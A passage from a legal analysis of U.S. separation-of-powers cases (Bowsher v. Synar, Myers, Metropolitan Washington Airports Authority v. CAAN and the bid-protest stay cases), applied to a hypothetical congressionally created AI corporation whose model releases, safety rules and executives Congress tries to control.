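| Write safety rules that bind outside users | No | Making rules under a statute is administering it. |
| Decide which companies qualify to use the models | No | The task resembles deciding which candidates qualify for public money. |
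| Sign a computing contract | Almost certainly not | The signer commits public money to a federal program. |
| Approve a model release | No | The panel would be deciding how the statute applies to a particular model. |
| Sue a customer for breaking the safety rules | No | Only properly appointed officers may bring enforcement suits. |

The computing contract is the least certain entry, because signing government contracts may not count as significant authority. Even if it doesn't, buying computing power for a federal program is hard to describe as helping Congress or as work well removed from administering the law. *Springer* supports this conclusion, because the Court there treated managing government property as executive work. The panel could still buy computers for its own studies.

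The first three answers depend on the panel's findings having no legal effect. Suppose the panel publishes a rating of each model's risk as low, medium or high with its study. The directors can still release a model rated "high", although they may have to explain themselves to a committee. Congress then amends the statute to bar the corporation from releasing any model rated "high". The panel's tests and study are the same, but a "high" rating now blocks release. That makes the rating a decision under a public law, much like the FEC's advisory opinions, which gave legal protection to anyone who relied on them. The amendment would be unconstitutional unless Congress changed how the panel's members are appointed.

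Advisory commissions on AI are lawful even when congressional leaders appoint some of their members, because the people who receive their advice are free to reject it. The panel's original ratings were lawful for the same reason. If Congress wants the ratings to bind the corporation, it can have the President appoint the panel with the Senate's consent, as it did with the election commissioners in 1976.

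## Bowsher v. Synar: managers removable by Congress

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the federal budget, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress may not reserve a power to remove an officer who executes the law, except by impeachment. Congress therefore cannot let the President or a board choose the managers and keep for itself a power to dismiss them. The Court ruled this way even though the official in that case had little reason to expect dismissal, since Congress had never removed anyone from his post.

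### *Myers v. United States* and the Senate's consent

The Court had rejected a smaller claim by Congress in *Myers v. United States* (1926). A statute let the President remove certain postmasters only with the Senate's consent, and he dismissed one without asking for it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that Congress could not "draw to itself, or to either branch of it, the power to remove", or a right to take part in removals. The Senate therefore cannot confirm the example corporation's seven directors and then insist on a second vote before a director is dismissed.

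Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the majority opinion in *Bowsher*, traced this rule to 1789. The First Congress, which included twenty delegates to the Constitutional Convention, debated whether the President could remove the Secretary of Foreign Affairs without the Senate's consent, and decided that he could. James Madison argued that critics already thought the Senate had too much executive power because of its role in appointments. He said a role in removals would strengthen their objection and make the President less responsible for his officials.

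Burger read this as rejecting any role for Congress in removing officers except through impeachment. That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the 1789 debate and the *Myers* statute both concerned the Senate acting without the House, while the removal clause in *Bowsher* required a measure that both houses passed and presented to the President.

### How the 1985 deficit law worked

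The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, set a maximum federal deficit for each fiscal year from 1986 to 1991. The limit fell to zero in the last year. If the expected deficit was too far above the limit, the government had to cut spending across the board, taking half from defence and half from other programs. The Act exempted some priority programs. The cuts came about as follows:

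1. Two budget directors estimated the deficit separately. One headed the President's Office of Management and Budget and the other the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress. Each calculated the necessary cuts program by program, and they sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).
2. The Comptroller General decided the final figures. He had to give the directors' report "due regard", but he used his own judgment and explained any differences in a report to the President.
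3. The President ordered the cuts. His order had to match the Comptroller General's report, and he could not recalculate the amounts.
4. Congress had a period in which it could reduce spending by law instead. If it did not, the order took effect.

President Reagan signed the Act on December 12, 1985, although he thought it unconstitutional for the Comptroller General to supervise the President. Within hours Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued, and eleven other members of Congress later joined him. A union of federal employees also sued because the Act had suspended its members' cost-of-living increases. On July 7, 1986, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the challengers.

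Burger rejected the argument by the Act's defenders that the Comptroller General's task was mechanical. He wrote that the Comptroller General had to interpret the Act and make judgments about the facts that determined how it applied, and he called interpreting a law in order to carry it out "the very essence" of executing it. He also pointed out that the Act gave the Comptroller General the final decision on the cuts and required the President to follow it.

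### A removal power that Congress had never used

The Comptroller General serves a single fifteen-year term. The President nominates him, from candidates whom congressional leaders recommend, and the Senate confirms him. Under a clause dating from 1921, Congress could remove him by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution required notice, an opportunity for a hearing and one of five grounds:

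- permanent disability
- inefficiency
- neglect of duty
- malfeasance
- a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude

Six people had served as Comptroller General since 1921, and Congress had not threatened to remove any of them. The Act's defenders therefore argued that no court should consider the removal clause until Congress tried to use it. Burger answered that an official who wants to keep his job will try to please whoever can take it away. He called the result a "here-and-now subservience" to Congress, a phrase he took from the lower court. He added that impeachment has not lost its force just because Congress seldom uses it.

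Burger reasoned that a power to dismiss the Comptroller General amounted to a veto over his decisions, because Congress could remove him, or threaten to, whenever it disliked how he carried out the law. *Chadha* had already ruled out such vetoes. Congress cannot execute the laws itself, so it cannot give that work to someone it controls.

The majority thought the five grounds for removal gave the Comptroller General too little protection, because "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" are broad terms and Congress would decide what they meant. The Constitutional Convention had refused to allow impeachment for "maladministration" after Madison warned that such a vague word would let officials serve only as long as the Senate liked. Burger also refused to consider whether the current Comptroller General was on good terms with Congress, because the separation of powers is meant to outlast any one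 official's relationships.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, quoted a congressman who had promised the House "absolute control of the man's destiny in office". Justice Byron White replied in dissent that this and similar remarks described an earlier version of the bill, which let Congress remove the Comptroller General without the President. White appears to be right about the dates, but the majority's main argument, about how an official behaves when Congress can dismiss him, does not depend on those remarks.

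### White's objection: the President has to sign

In 1920, Congress passed a bill giving itself sole power to remove the Comptroller General, by a resolution that would not go to the President. President Wilson vetoed the bill as unconstitutional, and the next year Congress provided for removal by joint resolution instead. White thought this change answered the objection from *Chadha*, because a joint resolution passes both houses and goes to the President for signature.

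White also thought the threat to the Comptroller General was trivial. If the President opposed his removal, Congress would have to override a veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators when every seat is filled and every member votes. Impeachment and conviction take only 218 representatives and 67 senators. The removal clause was therefore harder to use against the President's wishes than impeachment, a power everyone accepts that Congress has. White added that Congress could put more pressure on the Comptroller General by cutting his salary, staff or duties, all of which it may do by ordinary legislation.

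Burger replied briefly for the majority that the clause allowed removal by Congress alone, because Congress could override a veto. This is unconvincing, since Congress can pass any law over a veto and no one concludes from this that the President has no part in legislation.

A better answer to White starts from Burger's remark that the Comptroller General was removable "only at the initiative of Congress". Congress could at least begin to remove a Comptroller General who angered it, even if the President had no complaint, but the President could do nothing unless Congress acted first. An official in that position has more reason to worry about Congress than about the President, even if dismissal is unlikely.

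White's arithmetic also depended on the President objecting. If the President and a majority in Congress both wanted to remove the Comptroller General, 218 representatives and 51 senators would be enough, and "inefficiency" would be much easier to allege than a high crime.

### Stevens's different route

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed that the Act was invalid, but not because of the removal clause. He assumed that Congress would obey the law and remove the Comptroller General only on one of the stated grounds. The President had long been able to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission for similar causes, yet people generally regarded them as independent of him.

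Stevens relied instead on the Comptroller General's duties and legal status. Four of the official's five statutory duties in investigating public spending referred expressly to Congress. He reported to committees and could lend them his staff. Laws of 1945 and 1949 placed him in the legislative branch, and a law of 1950 called him "an agent of the Congress". Stevens reasoned that such an agent may assist Congress but cannot make policy that binds the nation, because Congress itself can do that only by passing a law. Stevens thought it did not matter whether the budget work was executive, because the character of much government work depends on the office that performs it.

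White objected that many officials have duties toward Congress. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, investigates and reports for Congress, and the Constitution requires the President to give it information. Stevens answered that the Comptroller General's office, unlike the Commission, functioned almost as permanent staff for Congress. His test works well for an official whose main job is to serve Congress, but it gives little guidance about one who divides her time between Congress and other work.

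The example corporation's chief executive would run the company and report to Congress only occasionally, so under Stevens's test she would probably not be an agent of Congress, even if Congress could dismiss her. But the five justices in the majority treated the removal power alone as decisive, and lower courts have to follow them.

### Blackmun's proposal to strike the removal clause

Justice Harry Blackmun thought Congress might well violate the separation of powers by taking part directly in removing an executive officer, but he saw no need to decide the question. Even if the two statutes were incompatible, he would have kept the deficit law and barred Congress from using the removal clause. He saw no sense in striking down one of the most important laws of recent decades to preserve a 65-year-old power that Congress had never used.

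The lower court had thought it must invalidate the deficit law, the statute the plaintiffs had challenged. Blackmun pointed out that the law would presumably have survived if the Comptroller General had sued fifteen minutes earlier to challenge the removal clause. He proposed that courts strike whichever provision Congress valued less, and both houses had told the justices that they would rather lose the removal clause.

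Burger gave two reasons for refusing to strike the removal clause. Doing so might have made the Comptroller General subordinate to the President and disrupted the many other statutes that assigned him duties. The deficit law also included a fallback in case a court invalidated the reporting procedure. A joint committee would turn the budget directors' figures into a joint resolution, and the cuts would take effect only if Congress passed it and the President signed it. The Court delayed its judgment for up to sixty days so that Congress could start using the fallback.

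Blackmun had the stronger argument about the fallback, which specified what should happen after a court struck down the reporting procedure but not whether the court should strike it down. The lower court gave a better reason for striking down the procedure instead of the removal power. It doubted that the House would have trusted anyone Congress could not remove with the automatic cuts, because members expected the President's budget office to favour the President. If so, a court that deleted the removal power would leave a law that Congress might never have passed.

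### A chief executive removable for "unsafe releases"

Suppose the example corporation's board hires the chief executive, but the corporation's statute lets Congress remove her for "unsafe releases" by joint resolution after a hearing. She is about to release a model that has passed the corporation's tests when a committee chairman writes to her that the release would be unsafe. She postpones the release, although no one in Congress has proposed a resolution to remove her.

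The clause would be unconstitutional even if she had ignored the letter. Deciding whether a model meets the statutory conditions for release is executing the law, and Congress has kept the power to dismiss the person who decides. A customer waiting for the model would not have to delay suing until Congress dismissed the manager, because the *Bowsher* majority found that a removal power influences an officer as soon as Congress holds it.

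More precise wording would not make the clause constitutional. Congress could replace "unsafe releases" with "releasing a model that has failed a test required by this Act", which would leave less room for a pretext. White would certainly have accepted that wording, but the majority's rule has no exception for narrow grounds.

Congress can reach much the same result by putting the test into the law and leaving dismissal to the board. The statute would forbid the release of any model that failed the test, and directors could dismiss a chief executive who broke the rule. If Congress insists on a clause letting it remove the chief executive itself, it should at least state what happens if a court finds the clause invalid. Otherwise the court might keep the clause and take away the chief executive's power over releases, as the *Bowsher* majority did with the Comptroller General's power over the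 budget.

### The bid-protest cases

*Bowsher* left the Comptroller General in office with many duties besides auditing, and some of them affect people outside Congress. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a company that loses a federal contract can protest to him. The agency must then usually halt the award, or the work, until he recommends what it should do. He could dismiss a frivolous protest at once, take up to 90 working days over a serious one, or take longer if he gave written reasons. Congress added this pause, called a stay, because agencies had been rushing contracts through so that his recommendations would come too late to change them.

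The Reagan administration told agencies to ignore the stay, arguing that an agent of Congress could not delay executive decisions. After *Bowsher*, two appeals courts rejected that argument.

The first dispute began after Ameron made the lowest bid to repair and clean sewers at the West Point military academy. The Army rejected the bid because it thought the company's bid bond did not meet the requirements, and went ahead with another contractor despite Ameron's protest. The Third Circuit upheld the stay in *Ameron, Inc. v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1986).

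The Army conceded that the Comptroller General could investigate and make recommendations, and that Congress could impose a stay of fixed length. It objected only to his power to shorten or lengthen the stay. Judge Edward Becker replied that interpreting a statute is not always executing it, since judges interpret statutes too. The Comptroller General could consider only how long he needed to decide the protest. He had no say in what the Army bought, from whom or at what price, and the Army could reject his recommendation. Congress may investigate the executive branch and may delay a decision while it does so.

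Becker also gave weight to the agency's power to override the stay. Before awarding a contract, an agency could proceed if "urgent and compelling circumstances" made it impossible to wait. After the award, it could also proceed if performance was in the best interests of the United States. The Army could therefore resist if the Comptroller General abused his power over timing.

The second case concerned fuel tanks for the Navy's F/A-18 aircraft. Lear Siegler bid $6,910,479 and Israel Military Industries bid $5,125,788. A law favouring American suppliers would have raised the Israeli bid by 50% for comparison, to about $7.7 million, but the Navy waived the increase. Lear Siegler protested on February 14, 1985, and five days later the Navy ignored the stay and awarded the contract to the Israeli company.

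In 1988, Judge Betty Fletcher upheld the stay for the Ninth Circuit in *Lear Siegler, Inc. v. Lehman*. She read *Bowsher* as forbidding an agent of Congress to exercise "ultimate authority" over an executive official. The Navy argued that the stay was unlawful because it bound people outside Congress. Fletcher answered that a committee's subpoena also does, and that a witness can lose as much time and money obeying one as a supplier loses to a delayed contract. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew part of her opinion in 1989, according to Wifcon, a website on federal contracting.

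Judges Becker and Fletcher both read *Bowsher* narrowly. Burger had treated the Comptroller General's judgments about facts and law as executive work, and only then added that they bound the President. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief For The Petitioners* argued that the stay let an agent of Congress intervene in the execution of the law, in direct conflict with *Bowsher*. The Supreme Court never ruled on that argument, and the stay remains in force. Becker and Fletcher probably reached the right result, because a temporary delay leaves the final decision to the agency. Their reasoning weakens the longer the stay lasts and the harder it is to override.

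Courts can review an agency's decision to override a stay. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit appeals court considered a contract that the government's purchasing agency had awarded to the same company for the third time. The agency had cited urgent and compelling circumstances to escape the stay (SmallGovCon, *Federal Circuit Refuses to Apply Stricter Injunctive Relief Test to GAO Stays*). The court declined to hold challengers to a heightened standard (Hopkins 2026, *Federal Circuit Rejects Proposed Heightened Standard for Challenging CICA Stay Overrides*). An override protects the agency, but the agency may have to defend it before a judge.

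Congress might copy this approach for the example corporation. It could let the Comptroller General hold a release for thirty days while he examines the test records, then publish a recommendation that the board could reject. The board could also end the hold early if it found in writing that the release was urgent, for instance because a new model fixes a security flaw in the old one. *Ameron* and *Lear Siegler* support this arrangement, although both were about government purchases and a court might see a model release differently. If the Comptroller General could renew the hold at will and the board could not override him, he would in effect decide whether the model was released, and *Bowsher* would forbid that.

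### Impeachment

Congress can remove the chief executive by impeachment because she is an officer of the United States, but nothing described above lets it dismiss her. Removal by impeachment takes a majority in the House and two-thirds of the senators present, and the President cannot veto it.

The grounds for impeachment are treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". A chief executive who took money from a chip supplier in return for a computing contract could clearly be impeached. Releasing a model after honestly misreading the test results probably would not be grounds, since the Constitutional Convention rejected "maladministration". White noted that it was unclear whether anyone other than Congress could enforce these limits, so the two-thirds vote may protect a chief executive more than the wording of the grounds does.

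The table compares impeachment with the invalid removal clause and with abolishing her post. It assumes that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Method | Votes needed | Grounds | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution that the President signs | 218 representatives, 51 senators | "Unsafe releases" | No |
| Joint resolution over a veto | 290 representatives, 67 senators | "Unsafe releases" | No |
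| Impeachment and conviction | 218 representatives, 67 senators | Treason, bribery, other high crimes and misdemeanors | Yes |
| Law abolishing the post | 218 and 51 with the President's signature, otherwise 290 and 67 | None required | Generally, but doubtful if aimed at her |

### Abolishing the office

White assumed that Congress may abolish an office by law. The 1921 statute that created the Comptroller General abolished two Treasury posts and gave their records and furniture to the new GAO. Congress could likewise abolish the chief executive's post at the example corporation and give its duties to the board, without having to show that she had done anything wrong.

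Abolishing an office is a less precise way to control a manager than using a removal clause. Congress loses the post along with the person, and must decide who will do the work. That makes it harder to threaten a chief executive over a single release, which helps to explain why Congress may abolish offices but may not keep the power to dismiss the people who hold them.

If Congress abolishes the post and creates an identical one under a new title the next day, the only practical effect is to remove the chief executive. No decision discussed here settles whether such a law would be valid, and White himself said that a joint resolution removing a particular officer might be unconstitutional. A court following *Bowsher* would have good reason to treat the two steps as a removal by Congress, even if the President had signed both laws.

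She could also argue that the law was a bill of attainder because it punished her without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down as a bill of attainder a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom members of Congress had accused of subversion. Leaving her name out of the statute would not necessarily defeat the argument if she alone held the post and the sponsors had said they wanted to punish her. A reorganization that permanently moved her duties to the board when her contract ended would be much easier to defend.

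## Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. CAAN: legislators on a supervising board

Congress might let others appoint and dismiss the managers, and require only that some of its own members approve their most important decisions. It did this in 1986 for two airports near Washington, giving nine members of Congress a veto over the authority that would run them. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the arrangement six to three, even though the nine members had never vetoed anything and their board was formally created under state law.

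### Why Congress gave up the airports

The federal government owned only two major commercial airports, Washington National and Dulles International. National, near the centre of the city, handled 14.2 million passengers in 1983, compared with 2.9 million at Dulles, which was in the Virginia countryside and consistently lost money. People under National's flight paths worried about noise, pollution and crashes, and those living closest wanted the government to close the airport or move flights to Dulles.

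Both airports needed building work, but Congress had not paid for a major project at either since it built Dulles in the early 1960s. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole concluded that only a regional authority could raise the money, because it could sell tax-exempt bonds. In 1984 she appointed a commission, which proposed an authority formed by agreement between Virginia and the District of Columbia. To keep the authority non-political, the commission recommended that no director hold political office. Virginia and the District passed the necessary laws in 1985, and the Senate approved a simple transfer of the airports to the authority in April 1986.

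House members objected that a local authority might move flights from National to Dulles. A subcommittee's staff therefore drafted three versions of a board of legislators with a veto, and the Justice Department reviewed them. Buckley (1990), in *Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority*, the appeals court's decision in the same case, recounts the advice that Assistant Attorney General John Bolton gave that August:

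- **A federal board.** Congress would create it and fill it with three members of each house and the Comptroller General. Bolton thought this clearly unconstitutional, because a committee would be legislating without both houses and the President. Some of its work would also be operational, which members of Congress may not do.
- **A state board with members appointed by Congress.** State law would create the board, but each house would still choose its members. Bolton thought Congress would still be running the airports through its agents.
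- **A state board with members chosen from lists.** The authority's directors would pick legislators from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and those legislators would serve as individual airport users. Bolton considered this acceptable, though not free from doubt, and advised Congress to keep its own role as small as possible.

Congress adopted the version with the lists. It gave less weight to Bolton's last piece of advice, reserving eight of the nine seats for members of committees that dealt with transport or spending.

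### What Congress kept

In March 1987 the Secretary leased both airports to the new Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority for fifty years, at $3 million a year in 1987 dollars. In return, the authority had to establish a nine-member Board of Review. Two members came from each of four committees: House Public Works and Transportation, House Appropriations, Senate Commerce, and Senate Appropriations. The ninth came alternately from the House and the Senate. Nobody representing Maryland, Virginia or the District could serve.

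The authority's directors had to submit five kinds of decision to the Board, and a decision did not take effect if the Board disapproved it:

- adopting the annual budget
- issuing bonds
- making, changing or repealing a regulation
- adopting or revising the master plan for the airports
- appointing the chief executive

The directors could change an airport's opening hours only by regulation, so the Board could veto those changes too. The Board could also require the directors to consider and vote on any matter concerning the airports. If no budget took effect, the authority could spend money only on existing debts, projects already authorized and routine operations.

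Congress added a disabling clause under which the authority would lose the power to make any of the five kinds of decision if a court order stopped the Board from working. If a court struck down only the veto, as the Supreme Court had in *Chadha*, the authority would therefore be unable to adopt a budget or hire a chief executive.

### The neighbours' standing to sue

In March 1988 the directors adopted a master plan that gave National a new terminal with gates for larger aircraft, along with new roads and parking. The Board of Review voted in April not to disapprove it. That November, Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise (CAAN) and two people living under National's flight paths sued.

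To have standing, a person must allege a personal injury that the challenged conduct caused and that a court order would probably remedy. The authority argued that the Board had not caused the noise, since it had merely let someone else's plan go ahead. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, answered that the directors knew about the veto when they drew up the plan, and that this "undoubtedly influenced" them. He cited no evidence that they had changed anything because of it. But Congress had created the Board to keep flights at National, so the directors probably felt some pressure to keep them there.

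Stevens also held that the neighbours did not have to wait for a veto before suing. He compared the threat of a veto to the sword hanging over Damocles, and repeated the phrase "here-and-now subservience" from *Bowsher*.

The disabling clause, which Congress had written to protect its control, helped the neighbours meet the last requirement. If the courts struck down the Board, the authority would lose the power to carry out the master plan, so winning the case would probably spare the neighbours the extra noise. Without the clause, the authority might have been able to go ahead with the plan anyway.

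The same reasoning could apply to people living beside a data centre that the example corporation plans to build. If a board of legislators could have vetoed the plan, the neighbours might challenge the board even if it had approved everything the directors proposed. Their challenge would be harder if the statute had no disabling clause, because they would need another way to show that removing the veto would help them.

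### The test for an agent of Congress

The authority's main defence was that the Board was not federal, since Virginia and the District had created the authority and its bylaws had established the Board. The local laws did little to support this argument. The D.C. Council's *District of Columbia Regional Airports Authority Act of 1985 Amendment Act* (1987) opens with findings about the federal Airports Act and its requirements for the authority.

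Stevens concluded that the Board was an agent of Congress, meaning a body that courts treat as acting for Congress because Congress controls its membership or tenure. He relied on a combination of four features:

- **Congress initiated it.** The government would hand over the airports only if the authority set up the Board.
- **Congress defined its powers.** The federal statute described the Board in much more detail than it described the authority's directors.
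- **It protected a federal interest.** Congress wanted the airports to run well, partly because its own members constantly travelled between Washington and their districts.
- **Only members of Congress could belong.** Stevens considered this the most significant feature.

He did not explain whether all four are necessary, so it is unclear whether a body that lacked one would escape the test.

Under the statute, the nine served "in their individual capacities, as representatives of users" of the airports. Stevens gave this wording no weight, because the statute did not require them to use the airports but did require most of them to sit on particular committees. House members had been candid about the purpose during debate, and one promised colleagues "more control than before". At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice asked whether the nine represented all users or only those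 with free parking spaces, and David Shapiro, arguing for the federal government in support of the Board, answered that they represented both.

Stevens found that Congress controlled appointments through the lists. The directors had to choose from them, and congressional leaders did not have to supply more names than there were seats. If the Speaker offered two names for two seats, the directors would have no choice. The President, by contrast, had to consider the names that congressional leaders recommended for Comptroller General but did not have to choose from them.

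The source of Congress's removal power was less obvious, because the statute contained no removal clause. The directors had passed resolutions allowing them to remove a Board member for cause. But the statute provided that the Board "shall consist" of members of the named committees. Each house controls its committee assignments, so it could end a member's service on the Board by taking him off the committee. As in *Bowsher*, Stevens thought it irrelevant whether Congress was likely to do this. Shapiro maintained that committee membership was only a qualification for appointment and that a member who lost it could stay on the Board. In the only case that had come up, however, Senator Nancy Kassebaum had resigned from the Board after leaving her committee.

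The authority's remaining argument relied on Congress's power to attach conditions when it disposes of federal property. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court had let Congress withhold highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to drink, even assuming that Congress could not set a national drinking age itself. The authority argued that Congress could likewise use a lease to get a veto it could not give itself directly. Stevens replied that *Dole* was about the division of power between the federal government and the states. A state can protect its own powers and may choose to give some up, but the separation of powers safeguards the whole public. Judge James Buckley had reached the same conclusion in the appeals court, reasoning that Virginia and the District could not authorize Congress to do what the Constitution forbade.

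This part of the ruling could matter for a private AI developer. Suppose the government agrees to buy 30% of a company if its bylaws create a panel of nine legislators who can veto model releases. The company could refuse, as Virginia could, but the panel would have all four of Stevens's features. Patti Goldman, the neighbours' lawyer, had warned at the argument that Congress could otherwise attach such committees to private bodies as well as states. A court would probably treat the panel as an agent of Congress, though the company could point out that, unlike its models, the airports had belonged to the government from the start.

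### Why the veto failed either way

The appeals court had described the Board's power over the airports as "quintessentially executive", but Stevens did not decide whether it was. If the power was executive, an agent of Congress could not hold it, as *Springer* and *Bowsher* had established. If it was legislative, Congress had to meet the requirements of bicameralism and presentment, and a vote by the Board's nine members met neither.

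Judge Buckley had called these objections two sides of the same coin, because *Chadha* requires Congress either to leave a delegated decision alone or to pass a new law. If a board of legislators vetoes a safety rule at the example corporation, it either makes a management decision or changes the law on its own, and it has no authority to do either.

Stevens accepted that the Board of Review might prove harmless, but he worried that it offered a "blueprint" for others. The federal government gives money or property to the states for many programs, and Congress could attach a board of its own members to each.

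### White's dissent

Justice Byron White, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Thurgood Marshall, wrote that the Supreme Court had never before used the separation of powers to invalidate a body created under state law. He argued that Congress had only made an offer, since the Board could not exist until Virginia and the District had passed laws, the authority had signed a lease, and its directors had adopted bylaws. If a federal condition made such a body federal, the separation of powers would also apply to state laws passed under all sorts of grant programs.

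White's position had some historical support. The Constitutional Convention considered barring federal officials from state office and decided against it. Roger Sherman warned that such a bar would create "a Kingdom at war with itself", and several members of the First Congress also served as state legislators or judges. Virginia and the District could therefore have put members of Congress on an airport board without federal prompting. *Dole* prohibits Congress only from inducing states to do things that would themselves be unconstitutional, so in White's view this inducement was lawful.

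White also denied that Congress controlled the Board. He argued that courts should, where they fairly can, read a statute to avoid constitutional problems. Members served six-year terms, which span three Congresses, so he thought it made sense to require a committee seat for appointment but not for remaining on the Board. The directors could reject every name on a list until they received one they liked, and only they could remove a member. The Court had recently allowed federal judges to help write sentencing guidelines because of their expertise, and White would not strike down the Board on the ground that "its members are too well qualified".

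Finally, neither Congress nor the President had objected to the Board, and White could find no earlier case in which the Court had struck down a body that both accepted. A President who disliked such arrangements could veto the bills that created them. The framers had feared an overbearing legislature, but Congress had transferred vast powers to the executive during the twentieth century.

White was more persuasive than Stevens about *Dole*. Stevens distinguished that case by saying that the separation of powers protects the public and not the states, but the division of power between federal and state governments protects the public too. White's account of the Board as a state body is less convincing. Virginia and the District were free to refuse the deal, but if they wanted the airports, they had to fill the Board with members of Congress. At oral argument, a justice asked whether any of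 the founders had approved of a state office that only a federal officeholder could hold, and the authority's lawyer, William Coleman, said no. The disabling clause is also hard to reconcile with White's view, because a state body would not ordinarily lose its main powers under federal law when nine members of Congress stopped supervising it.

The President's agreement deserves less weight than White gave it. A President who signs such a law also binds his successors, who would need Congress to repeal it. One justice remarked at oral argument that the Court sometimes protects the executive "against its own improvidence".

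### The Incompatibility Clause

White's strongest arguments would not support a board of legislators at the example corporation, which is federal from the start. He wrote that if the Board of Review had exercised federal executive authority, the Court could simply have relied on two express limits in Article I, section 6. So even the three dissenters would probably have rejected such a board at a federal AI enterprise.

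The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1974 that the Ineligibility Clause and the Incompatibility Clause restrict members of Congress in different ways. The Incompatibility Clause bars anyone who holds an office under the United States from serving in either house at the same time. The Ineligibility Clause bars members from appointment to any civil office that was created, or whose pay rose, during the term for which they were elected.

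A member can comply with the Incompatibility Clause by resigning from Congress, but resigning does not end ineligibility. If Congress created the example corporation in the second year of a senator's six-year term, she could not become one of its directors for the next four years, even if she left the Senate immediately.

The neighbours had invoked both clauses, but Stevens said in a footnote that he did not need to address them. He also did not decide whether the Board's method of appointment violated the Appointments Clause. White suspected that the majority avoided these questions because it was uneasy about its own claim that the Board had federal power. Another possible reason is that the Incompatibility Clause applies to someone who holds an "Office under the United States", and a part-time seat on a board established by a regional authority may not be one. The test for an agent of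 Congress does not require an office, so Stevens could avoid that question. Shapiro had conceded at the argument that the Board would violate the Incompatibility Clause if it were effectively a federal agency.

The clause has rarely mattered in court, partly because few people can sue to enforce it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974). An association of current and former military reservists who opposed the Vietnam War sued on behalf of all citizens and taxpayers to challenge members of Congress for belonging to the reserves. The Court counted 107 members of Congress in the reserves, 73 of them in the Retired Reserve.

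In the trial court's ruling, *Reservists Committee To Stop War v. Laird*, Gesell (1971) noted that no court had ever determined what the clause meant. The Supreme Court did not decide its meaning. It held that the reservists lacked standing because they had suffered no injury beyond one that all citizens shared, even if that left nobody able to sue.

*Schlesinger* would not bar every challenge to a legislator serving on the example corporation's board. A company that lost access to a model because of the board's decision would have an injury of its own, as the airport's neighbours did. Enforcement is more difficult when the public's only complaint is that a legislator should not hold a federal post.

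### The Smithsonian and other mixed boards

Members of Congress sit on some federal bodies. Six serve with the Chief Justice on the Board of Regents of the Smithsonian Institution, which runs national museums. At the Supreme Court argument, the justices repeatedly asked Goldman why the six legislators' membership was lawful if the airport board was not.

Goldman suggested that the Smithsonian regents' powers might not amount to significant authority. A justice asked what would follow if the regents had "the power of a board". Goldman conceded that members of Congress might then be unable to exercise that power. She added that she did not know the Smithsonian's arrangements well and that they were not before the Court.

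Another justice asked about a federal commission on historical publications and records, whose members include one senator, one representative and a judge. Goldman thought this was certainly lawful if the commission only gave advice. That follows from *Buckley v. Valeo*, which allowed congressional appointees to do work that Congress could do itself. The fact that judges serve on such bodies does not show that legislators may, because the Incompatibility Clause does not apply to judges.

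The Smithsonian's board is harder to defend than the records commission because it governs museums rather than only giving advice, and Sutherland had already refused in *Springer* to treat the Smithsonian as a general precedent. Unlike a board that controls safety rules or airport traffic, the regents make few decisions that bind people outside the institution. But their board probably owes its survival as much to long acceptance and the shortage of people with standing to object as to any settled legal principle.

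Congress could not safely rely on the Smithsonian as a precedent for putting legislators on the example corporation's board, because the corporation's directors issue binding rules and decide which models the public may use.

### The five decisions at the example corporation

Suppose Congress copies the Board of Review and gives nine members of its technology and spending committees a veto over the example corporation. The airport decisions would translate roughly as follows.

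| Airport decision | Example corporation | What the nine could block |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Annual budget | Money for a new training run |
| Bonds | Borrowing and long-term computing contracts | An expansion of computing capacity |
| Regulations | Safety rules for outside users | A stricter testing requirement |
| Master plan | Plans for model releases and data centres | The release of a new model |
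| Choice of chief executive | Choice of chief executive | A candidate they distrust |

None of these vetoes would be lawful, whichever committees the nine members came from. The veto over the chief executive would also be defective because it would give House members a binding vote on an officer's appointment, as the 1974 election law did.

The comparison between a master plan and a model release is the loosest, since an airport plan governs years of construction and a release may be a single decision. But the directors would probably respond to both vetoes the same way, by withdrawing or changing a proposal they expected the nine legislators to reject.

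Congress also set some airport policy by ordinary law. The U.S. Code's *Lease of Metropolitan Washington Airports* requires the authority to run both airports as a unit and as the area's primary airports throughout the lease. The U.S. Code's *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* still allows changes to opening hours only by regulation. Congress could similarly require the example corporation to change public access to its models only through a published rule. That would be lawful as long as no group of legislators could veto the rule.

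Copying the disabling clause would be a serious mistake. Once a court struck down the board of legislators, the directors could not change a safety rule or replace a chief executive who resigned. They could still pay for electricity and staff under a provision like the airports' budget rule. But if users then discovered a dangerous flaw in a released model, the directors could not tighten the rules on its use until Congress passed a law, and a delay of several months would be harder for the public to tolerate than a similar delay in building an airport terminal.

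## Hechinger: members chosen from congressional lists

After the Supreme Court struck down the Washington airports' Board of Review in June 1991, Congress rebuilt the board. Members no longer had to belong to Congress, and they lost their veto. But congressional leaders still supplied the candidates, and in 1994 two federal courts found the new board unconstitutional too. Their decisions show the limits on what Congress can do with a mandatory list, meaning a list of candidates from congressional leaders that the appointing authority must choose from. A 2026 AI bill also relies on lists from congressional leaders.

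### The board that Congress rebuilt

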